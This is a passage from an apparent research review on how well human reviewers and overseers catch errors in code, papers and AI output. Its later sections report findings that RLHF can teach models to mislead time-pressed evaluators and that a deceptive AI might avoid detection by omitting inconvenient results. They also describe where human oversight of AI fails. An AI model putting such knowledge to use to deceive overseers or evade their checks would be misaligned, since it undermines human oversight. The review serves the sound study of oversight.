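Records from real projects show what reviewers miss in everyday work. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared two groups of reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system. In 516 reviews, someone caught a security flaw. In the other 374, reviewers approved code containing a flaw that was discovered later.

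How often reviewers caught a flaw depended heavily on its type. They caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous, which a person can recognize from a line or two. But they missed 72 of 81 failures to check input and 62 of 65 cases where a program used a resource after releasing it. Paul and colleagues concluded that reviewers were more likely to miss flaws they could find only by running the code or understanding a larger part of it. This fits the idea that delocalized defects are harder to find.

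The numbers are not true catch rates, because the researchers collected the two groups of reviews in different ways. They searched review comments for flaws that reviewers caught, and bug reports for flaws that reviewers missed. Neither group includes flaws that nobody has found.

Surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that finding security flaws takes special skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. Another likely explanation is that projects give their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes. The researchers adjusted for how complex the code was and how many directories the change affected, but those measures may not capture how subtle a flaw is. Reviewers' totals also grow over time, so if more of the missed flaws came from later years, experienced reviewers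 would appear to miss more even if experience wasn't the cause.

Experience with the code seemed to help. Reviewers were more likely to catch a flaw if they had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of the same file, or if they and the author had often reviewed each other's work. They were also more likely to catch one when the change was meant to fix a bug, perhaps because they were already expecting problems. They were less likely to catch one when the change affected many directories. Longer reviews caught more flaws, but the researchers measured the time from the start of a review to its end, which includes time when nobody was reading the code.

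A laboratory might therefore learn more from asking how well a reviewer knows a particular part of the code than from counting years of service. This knowledge may be hard to maintain if AI agents rewrite the code faster than reviewers can learn it.

General programming experience seems to help people write secure code, with or without AI. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) gave 159 developers a web programming task. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, another used the paid version, and a third worked without AI. The researchers checked the finished programs for five common kinds of vulnerability. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, while neither version of Gemini made a significant difference.

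This experiment tested how well people write code, not how well they review it. But developers who use an assistant must decide which suggestions to accept, so part of the benefit of experience could come from rejecting bad ones. Jost and colleagues cite an experiment with 47 students and professionals in which those with security experience were less likely to trust and copy an AI assistant's output. Their own result doesn't separate the benefit of such caution from that of the code developers wrote themselves.

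### Comparing ability with other ways to find more defects

In Baum and colleagues' statistical model, developers who scored seven points higher on the working memory test (one standard deviation in this group) found about 0.6 more of the six delocalized defects. Developers who spent 28 more minutes on the reviews also found about 0.6 more of these defects, and about two more defects overall. The three reviews took an average of about an hour in total, so a developer with an average working memory might roughly match one with a very good working memory by spending about 50% longer.

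| Difference | Defects counted | Change in share found, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more working memory | 6 delocalized defects | +10 |
| 28 more minutes of review | 6 delocalized defects | +10 |
| 28 more minutes of review | All 22 defects | +9 |
| A small change instead of a 490-line one | Arguments in the wrong order | +40 |
| An instruction to look for security problems | Log flaw and password flaw | +43 and +40 |

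Only the last row comes from a randomized comparison. Developers who took longer may have been more motivated, so making a bored reviewer stay for another 28 minutes might achieve little. The figure for working memory is also uncertain, and the figure for general ability could be larger or smaller. Even so, a laboratory would probably gain more at first from giving reviewers clear instructions and smaller changes to review than from choosing reviewers with better working memory, and the first two are much easier to arrange.

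However, smaller changes can spread a mistake across separate reviews. If an AI agent submits `transfer` on Monday and `refund` on Thursday, each change is short and easy to read, but the second reviewer may never look at `transfer`, where part of the mistake is. Splitting up a large change helps most when its parts don't depend on one another.

Running the code could make some of these defects much easier to find. A single test of `refund` would show the customer's balance going down instead of up, and one negative number would expose the flaw in the vacation program. Participants in the experiments by Baum and Braz used browser-based tools that let them read and comment on the code but not run it. The results are therefore little evidence of how much ability helps reviewers invent good tests, which may be where ability matters most.

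Telling reviewers to look for one kind of fault may draw their attention away from others, as with radiologists searching for nodules. Better working memory could help reviewers find an unexpected fault that is spread across several files, but none of these experiments tested people on such faults.

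## Experiments with planted and known errors in research papers

An overseer deciding whether to believe an AI system's research is in much the same position as a peer reviewer, a researcher who reads a paper for a journal and advises the editor whether to publish it. Reviewers usually work from the written report alone. They can't run a paper as they could run a program, and some of the worst faults are omissions.

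### What reviewers miss

The best-known experiment took place at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues described it in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004) and *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials, which compare randomly assigned groups. They then sent the papers, several months apart, to 607 of the journal's reviewers, though not everyone reviewed all three.

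On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. They most often noticed biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial forms its groups that can make the groups differ from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper noticed this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Biased randomization is a textbook flaw, and code reviewers likewise found SQL injection far more often than a less familiar vulnerability.

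Other studies found similar or worse results. In 1998, William Baxt and colleagues reported that reviewers for an emergency medicine journal missed about two-thirds of the major errors in an invented manuscript. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report.

Among the BMJ reviewers who went on to review a second paper, 70% had still correctly recommended rejecting the first. They didn't need to find all nine major errors to reject it, and some probably stopped looking once they had found enough. But they had nine chances to find a major error. If a paper had only one, and reviewers found it at the same average rate, about 70% of them would miss it. An AI system's report with a single hidden flaw would be more like a paper with one error than a paper with nine.

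The reviewers also differed a good deal from one another. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, the number of major errors that reviewers found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good and only luck separated them, it would have been at most

√(9 × 0.287 × 0.713) = 1.36

where 0.287 is the average share of errors they found. Luck therefore explains at most about half of the variance. The rest corresponds to real differences between reviewers, with a standard deviation of at least 1.3 errors. A reviewer one standard deviation above average would find almost four errors instead of 2.6. In the lie-detection experiments, by contrast, luck explained nearly all the differences between judges.

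These differences between reviewers may not come from ability. Effort varied too. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviews in this trial took just under two hours on average, with a standard deviation of more than an hour. Some reviewers discovered that the papers came from published articles. A few of them assumed the work must be good, while others guessed that someone had tampered with it and looked harder. Nobody scored mistaken complaints, so a reviewer who complained about everything would have looked like a good one.

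### Training and checklists

After the first paper, one group of the BMJ's reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a training package to study at home, and a third got no training.

| Paper | No training | Workshop | Home study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2–3 months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third, about 6 months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

The table shows the average number of major errors found, out of nine. Training helped reviewers find almost one more error in the second paper. The advantage was smaller in the third paper and was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' results on the first paper and for the number of comparisons.

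Some of the benefit may have lasted. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* reviews 10 trials, but its figures on error detection come from only one. In that trial, 418 reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without. These figures match those for the BMJ's third paper, so they are almost certainly the same data with the two trained groups combined. Cochrane estimates the gain at 0.55 errors (95% interval 0.20 to 0.90) but has little confidence in the estimate.

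Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. For the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. This was the right advice because all the papers in the experiment were bad, but the trained reviewers might also have recommended rejecting more good ones.

A tool that asks reviewers specific questions may help more than a day's training. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues tested an online tool based on CONSORT, a standard list of what a report of a randomized trial should contain. Early-career researchers used it to check 120 manuscripts for inadequately reported items, such as how patients were randomized. The study compared their assessments with the journals' usual peer reviews.

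| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers with the tool | 84% | 37% | 1.31 |
| The journals' usual reviewers | 19% | 20% | about 0 |

The junior researchers raised more false alarms, but they were also much better at telling inadequate items from adequate ones. They weren't necessarily more skilled, because the usual reviewers wrote whatever they thought worth mentioning, and any item they didn't mention counted as approved. A senior reviewer may have noticed a missing detail and considered it too minor to report.

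Checklists made no clear difference in the code review experiment by Braz and colleagues, perhaps because some items required technical knowledge. Checking whether a paper explains how patients entered each group requires much less knowledge. Checklists may also help only if reviewers have to answer every item. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check reporting lists had little or no effect on how complete the papers were, and reviewers can easily ignore an email.

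### Who reviews better

Editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* rate every review on a scale from 1 to 5. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) used 2,856 of these ratings to test whether the backgrounds of 306 reviewers predicted the quality of their reviews. Academic rank, training in appraising research and having led a funded project made no clear difference. Reviewers at university-run hospitals did somewhat better, and there were signs that those less than ten years out of training did too.

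Even with all this information, the statistical model barely distinguished acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones. Given one of each, it would have picked the acceptable one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Callaham and Tercier summarize earlier studies, which had mixed results. At the BMJ, reviewers under 40 and those with training in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these factors explained only 2% of the variation in quality. The time reviewers said they had spent did not predict quality. In a study of 201 specialists in internal medicine, reviewers who were under 40, worked at a leading American institution, knew the editor personally and didn't know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for those with none of these characteristics.

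Working at a leading institution is perhaps the closest any of these studies came to measuring general ability, but people at such places may also have better training and more helpful colleagues. Only 4% of the reviewers had all four characteristics. Only three editors rated the reviews, and they may have favoured people they knew.

These studies measured credentials and editors' ratings, not general ability or the number of errors found. An editor may give a high rating to a clear, constructive review that misses a fatal flaw. The reviewers were also a highly selected group. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* stops using people who regularly write poor reviews, and its editors try to match each paper to someone who knows the topic. Only 7% of the reviews in Callaham and Tercier's study were unsatisfactory. This range restriction could make ability and expertise look less important than they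 are. In a 2026 review of randomized experiments on peer review, Boudreau notes that researchers have done little to establish cause and effect.

Practice doesn't seem to make reviewers better. Science News' *Peer review* describes a later analysis by Callaham of more than 14,000 reviews by about 1,000 people at the same journal. Their ratings fell by an average of 0.04 points a year. At that rate, a reviewer would take more than 12 years to lose half a point, which is roughly the drop an editor would notice. Only about 1% of reviewers improved notably. The slow decline may be due more to reduced effort than to reduced skill, since senior researchers have more competing obligations.

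Kahneman and Klein's account would predict this lack of improvement, because reviewers rarely learn which errors they missed. The journal tried sending reviewers the editor's comments on their work, but most did not improve, and according to Callaham, poor reviewers got worse. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, Houry, Green and Callaham (2012) paired 24 new reviewers with mentors from the journal's top 5% of reviewers. The mentored reviewers' average rating was 3.5, compared with 3.4 for 22 new reviewers without mentors. The trial was small, so a true gain of up to about 0.6 points is possible. Neither experiment used planted errors to show reviewers exactly what they had missed.

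A laboratory would therefore learn little about candidates for an oversight job from their CVs. The BMJ experiment suggests that the laboratory could learn more by testing them on papers with planted errors. It would need to use several papers on different days, because a person's result on one paper also depends on how hard they worked on it.

### Research teams with and without AI

Having the data and code should make errors easier to find. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) gave both to 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, in 103 teams of about three. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a published result, look for errors in the code or data, and suggest further checks.

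The 12 papers came from leading journals in economics, political science and psychology. They contained real mistakes that the organizers had found earlier and kept private. Major errors, such as a wrongly defined variable, were those that could affect the paper's claims. All the mistakes had remained after peer review, although the reviewers may never have looked at the code.

Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned each team to work without AI, use ChatGPT freely, or let ChatGPT lead. In the AI-led teams, people had to pass everything to ChatGPT and agreed not to read the paper, code or data themselves.

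| Outcome | Without AI | With AI assistance | Led by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found, on average | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found, on average | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The experiment ran in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the results for AI-led teams are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The difference between teams without AI and AI-assisted teams is more relevant to overseers, because it concerns how people work with an assistant. After adjustment for factors such as academic position, teams without AI found about one more major error than AI-assisted teams (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7).

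The gap was smaller for errors that the organizers already knew about. Teams missed about 85% of these on average, and AI-assisted teams missed only 4 percentage points more than teams without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of the advantage of working without AI may therefore come from errors that were not on the organizers' list. Teams without AI also reported about 0.4 more false errors per team than AI-assisted teams, though this could also be chance.

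The AI-assisted teams may have left some of the checking to ChatGPT. Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that researchers without AI may have tried harder because they felt their professional skill was being tested. But over-reliance doesn't explain everything. Among AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more found slightly more errors, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

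The experiment shows how hard the task is for able people, though it didn't measure general ability. The adjusted differences between the groups imply that even the teams without AI missed roughly 78% of the known errors. These teams were made up of trained researchers who had the data and code and knew they were supposed to look for mistakes. They had other tasks to finish that day and weren't rewarded for finding more errors, so more time or motivation might have helped.

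### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems have become much better at finding errors in papers since 2024. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Litvak ran the last of these tests in June 2026, so today's best systems would probably do better. Litvak also cites a similar study in eight fields, in which the best result was 71.6%.

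These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% that the BMJ's reviewers found, because the errors were different and no people took Litvak's test. Litvak also didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the 10 papers. Many of these may have concerned real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked. Systems that made more comments generally found more of the planted errors, so some may have done better only because they had a lower threshold for commenting.

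All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the plan for a study in advance) and about whether the authors had reported every measure they took. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this. But the usual reviewers in Chauvin and colleagues' study mentioned only 19% of inadequately reported items, so people also miss omissions when nothing prompts them to look. A deceptive system might therefore be less likely to be caught if it leaves out an inconvenient result than if it makes one up.

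In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors included wrong equations, inconsistent numbers and claims that the cited papers didn't support. Some AI systems received only a one-sentence request for a referee report, while others got detailed instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of errors found.

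| System | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools for running code | 29% | 61% | 34% | 73% |

With the short request, the choice of model made a difference of about 50 percentage points. Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. When Claude had tools, detailed instructions also led it to check the numbers by running code. On the astrophysics papers, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs with detailed instructions and none with the short request. Similarly, human code reviewers caught far more security flaws when told to look for them, although a language model's response to instructions isn't evidence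 about people.

Skepthical, a system by Zubeldia and colleagues, had the best result on astrophysics papers, 71%. It has to retrieve and read the cited papers, and it caught 47% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. Claude could also have retrieved the cited papers but never did. Retrieval gave no clear advantage on machine-learning papers, where the models seemed to know the literature already.

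Unlike Litvak, Zubeldia and colleagues also tested copies of the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about these copies were clearly false. This figure is a share of complaints, whereas the false-alarm rate used in signal detection is a share of sound items. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% were false for astrophysics and 67% for machine learning.

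Planted errors may differ from the faults that matter most in real papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms, judging whether each was correct and, if so, whether it was important and supported by enough evidence.

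| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Human whom the scientists rated highest on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Human whom they rated lowest | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top human reviewer on the combined measure, although it made more mistakes. The comparison may favor the AI systems, which could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a handicap, but it also encouraged the systems to leave out minor points, which lower a reviewer's score on this measure.

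The gap between the best and worst human reviewers suggests that reviewers of the same paper differ in quality. But the scientists chose the best and worst after reading the reviews, so luck alone would produce some gap.

Kim and colleagues also found that human reviewers noticed different things from one another. When two people reviewed the same paper, only about 26% of one person's criticisms had a counterpart in the other's review. AI systems repeated one another much more. Of all possible pairs of criticisms, one from each reviewer, about 21% made the same point when both reviewers were AI systems, compared with 3% when both were human. Pooling reviews should therefore add more when some of the reviewers are human. But 26% of the AI systems' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made, and most of those were correct.

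The scientists identified weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. The systems sometimes misunderstood the accepted methods of a subfield, lost track of information spread across a long paper and its supplements, or exaggerated minor problems. Domain expertise would help an overseer correct the misunderstandings and exaggerations. Losing track of scattered information resembles missing delocalized defects in code, where working memory may help.

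An overseer with an AI reviewer still has to decide which of its criticisms are right. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear, and even specialists found it hard to agree on which ones. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed about correctness 86% of the time. But they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, because they rated most criticisms as correct.

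## Experiments in which people judge AI output

An overseer can catch a wrong AI answer by already knowing the right one, or by finding a fault in the answer itself. Most experiments in which people judge AI output don't separate these two methods. The difference matters because an overseer's own knowledge will help less as AI answers increasingly go beyond it.

### Persuasive answers and debate

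Developers often train language models to give answers people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues showed that such training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators with limited time. This gives some support to Bowkis and colleagues' argument that training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the others. But people in a hurry miss things they would otherwise find, so the result doesn't show that human judgement has a fixed limit.

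One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. A judge who can't solve a problem might still notice when one side exposes a flaw in the other's argument. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debate led to better judgements than "consultancy", where a single consultant argues for one answer. The researchers choose that answer so that the consultant is right half the time. Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more with stronger AI consultants, and became less accurate as a result.

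Consultancy of this kind is easy to beat, because a judge who always accepts the advice will be right only 50% of the time. In real use, a model defends its own answer, so if it is right 75% of the time, a judge can score 75% without checking anything. An oversight method is useful only if it helps the judge beat that score. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with such a method than by consulting a modern frontier model.

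The debate experiments compared methods, so they provide little evidence about which people make good judges. Engels and colleagues did vary the judge's general ability in their AI-only debates, and more capable judges won more often. However, Recchia and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the questions stayed the same. The more capable judges may have known more of the answers without being better at weighing arguments.

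### What the judges already knew

An earlier experiment had seemed to show that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while talking to a language model, and they did better than either the model alone or people without its help.

A person and a model together can outscore the model alone even if the person never catches an error by questioning the model. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions, and a person knows the answers to 30, including 12 that the model gets wrong. If the person answers those 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, together they get 72 right.

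Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs of this strategy. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had exposed many of the model's errors, one would expect people who had longer conversations to answer correctly more often. The evidence is indirect, though, because hard questions may both take longer and produce more wrong answers. On a reading comprehension task, conversation length made no difference.

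Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer themselves. They gave 192 people from an online panel four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a guess, questioned a GPT-3.5 model and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually right but sometimes wrong. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

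Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's original choices. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments made no significant difference overall, but those participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. This last comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

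Participants also took four reasoning tests. One tested numeracy, with questions about probabilities and percentages. In another, participants judged whether conclusions follow from premises, including traps such as "All dogs have legs. German Shepherds have legs. So German Shepherds are dogs." The other two were a set of trick questions, similar to the bat-and-ball problem, and a long logic puzzle.

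| Test | Correlation with accuracy on the main task |
|---|---|
| Numeracy | 0.25 |
| Logical conclusions | 0.15 |
| Trick questions | Not significant |
| Logic puzzle | Not significant |

This is one of the few experiments with AI output that provides evidence about general ability, and the result is weakly positive. With 192 participants, the correlation between numeracy and accuracy has a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.38. Four questions are a poor measure of a person's skill, so the true relation could be much stronger. But accuracy was scored on all four questions, and participants could get three of them right by trusting the model. More numerate participants may therefore have been better at accepting good advice without being better at catching bad advice. Numeracy was also no longer a significant predictor in the fuller statistical models.

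Each participant faced one question on which the model had originally been wrong, and 72 of the 192 still answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had switched to supporting the right answer. Another 12 participants were right by accident or for other reasons unrelated to the model's replies. The remaining 40 had drawn out contradictions, or worked out the answer from the model's replies when they asked in different ways. Careful questioning therefore exposed about one in five of the model's errors (40 of 192). Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stayed consistent would have given these participants much less evidence of its errors.

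### How an AI answer hides differences between people

A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and let them look things up. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on the same kinds of topic. For each one, they read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but it didn't help. Those who had the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%.

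Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what you already believe. An AI answer with a false conclusion can still contain many true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they confirmed one. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not stop people from becoming more confident in wrong answers.

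Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, so seeing the answers gave the others almost no advantage. But the ten differed from one another far more than the others did.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer and list of points to check | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI | 73% | 12 points |

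On a test of 48 questions, luck alone would give a standard deviation of at most

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 48) = 0.064

or 6.4 points. The spread among people without AI was nearly twice that, which implies real differences between them. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The people who saw the AI's answers differed no more than luck would allow. This is what one would expect if they mostly accepted the same answers, since people who always accept will all get the same score.

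If this pattern is general, a laboratory could hire excellent overseers and then lose most of the benefit by showing them the AI's conclusion first. But the evidence is limited. With only ten people, the true standard deviation could be from about 8 to 22 points. Recchia and colleagues also recruited the ten separately instead of assigning people at random, and the low scorers may just have tried less hard.

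The researchers didn't test anyone's general ability in this experiment, but they asked about experience. Having worked or studied in medicine or law, or having learned an invented language, did not significantly predict better answers. This is weak evidence about expertise, because only 16 people reported medical experience and 10 legal experience, and their experience would have helped with only some of the questions.

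### Automation bias and who resists it

Automation bias can lead people to accept a machine's wrong answer even when they could easily have found the right one themselves. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found this bias gets worse when people have more to think about at once.

The best evidence on general ability comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and could consult an AI assistant. Hidden instructions randomly made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Shaw thinks AI encourages this partly because its answers sound confident and show few signs of doubt (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). People normally use such signs, among other cues, to decide whether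 to trust an adviser.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants who received faulty AI advice were right only about 31% of the time. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it was wrong. People with higher fluid intelligence and people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted faulty advice better, while those who trusted the technology more were easier to mislead. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* adds that people with high fluid intelligence consulted the AI less often and overruled it more often when it was wrong.

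So intelligence seems to help people reject wrong AI answers, at least to puzzles of this kind. But intelligent people are good at solving these puzzles themselves. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents will reject an AI's claim that it costs 10 cents, without any special skill at judging AI. The advantage might disappear on problems that nobody in the study could solve. Part of the effect could also come from a general reluctance to rely on AI, because people who consult it less avoid more of its mistakes, though they also miss more of its good advice.

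People may be less protected when an AI argues for a falsehood. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people to rate how likely 20 news headlines or trivia statements were to be true. After each rating, an AI system gave a verdict, and participants could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately false. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3. The researchers told participants about the deception only afterwards.

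False verdicts shifted people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. Participants also answered three questions from an extended cognitive reflection test, puzzles of the kind that predicted skill with news headlines in Sultan and colleagues' analysis. Danry and colleagues concluded that doing well on these questions did not necessarily protect people from the deceptive explanations. Three questions are a very rough measure, so this is weak evidence that reflective people are no harder to deceive. The model was also primitive by today's standards, and a current one could presumably write better explanations.

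People were less likely to believe deceptive explanations that did not logically support the verdict. For example, one explanation argued that a headline about the television network Newsmax planning to expand was true because the network supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true even if the network had no plans to expand. A reader can notice this gap by reasoning alone, but needs knowledge or research to detect an invented fact in a logically valid explanation. Intelligence by itself should therefore help people detect bad arguments more than false premises.

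### Experts who knew the AI could be wrong

Unlike the participants in these experiments, professional overseers know that finding mistakes is part of their job. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested people in a similar position. Its 12 experts, all with a degree and teaching experience, scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, not copy them.

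The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts disagreed with 44% of these planted errors, and also with 10% of the AI's correct scores. This gives

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

which is more than five times the 0.20 typical of people judging recorded lies, though the tasks are very different. The experts noticed large errors more often than small ones.

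| Size of planted error | Share the experts caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 |

A four-point error on this scale gives the lowest possible score to something that deserved the highest, or the reverse, and the experts missed almost half of these errors. They had already scored the same videos themselves, so they had their own scores to compare with the AI's. Dong and colleagues had removed any planted error that viewers couldn't verify from the video. The catch rate might be lower in ordinary work, where some errors take outside knowledge to recognize.

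The experts changed 21% of their own scores where the AI's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognize a bad AI output without changing their rating. In this experiment, keeping the rating was usually right. An expert who had given a video 4 for pacing and then saw the AI give it 1 could reject the AI's score by leaving the 4 alone. Experts revised about 66 of the 312 ratings that involved planted errors, and only about 11 of those revisions (17%) moved towards the false score. Judging the videos first seems to have kept the experts from adopting false scores, even when they failed to object to them.

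In many real systems, however, the AI's decision takes effect unless somebody stops it, so overseers must act on faults as well as notice them. Gaube and colleagues treat success in detecting errors as dependent on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available interventions work. Greater ability improves only the second of these. A laboratory could address some of the rest by having overseers record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, and by automatically sending serious disagreements to a second reviewer.

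One example from Dong and colleagues shows that the kind of expertise matters, although they didn't measure the experts' general ability or relate the catch rate to expertise. In a biology video about meiosis, the process that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator said that DNA is copied during a stage called prophase I. Cells actually copy their DNA before meiosis starts. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, and one commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge. The AI system spotted the mistake. Many biology students would have spotted it too, so these experts lacked a particular piece of knowledge.

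### Experience with the subject and with AI

Medical experiments have tested more directly whether expertise protects people from bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions for some breast scans. The suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience, though the most experienced were the least affected. An experienced radiologist can form an independent opinion from the scan and compare the AI's suggestion with it. This advantage comes from domain expertise, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more intelligent beginner would also resist wrong suggestions.

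Experience with AI can also help. Russell and colleagues found in 2025 that people who often use language models for writing are very good at recognizing AI-written articles, and far better at it than people who rarely use the models. Through heavy use, they had apparently learned the words and structures that models tend to use. This fits Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise, since regular users see many examples and know which ones came from a model.

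Learning to recognize AI-written text is much easier than learning to recognize when it is false. Frequent users always know that the text they get from an AI is AI-written, but they often don't learn whether it is accurate, so the experience that teaches them to recognize AI text may do little to help them catch errors. An overseer usually knows already that an AI produced the work, so skill at recognizing AI text is useful mainly for finding undisclosed AI involvement, such as an agent posing as a human contributor to a software project.

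### Rejecting good advice

Overseers can also make a good system worse by overruling it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 members of the public to judge ten written statements about events such as operations and car accidents. Half the statements were lies. Participants saw predictions they believed came from an AI lie detector, on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful, and gave their own judgement on the same scale. In fact, the researchers knew which statements were true and made up the predictions to be either 54% or 89% accurate. They told participants the accuracy.

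The measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that someone would rate a randomly chosen true statement as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| Accuracy of the AI | AUC of the AI alone | AUC of people who saw its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

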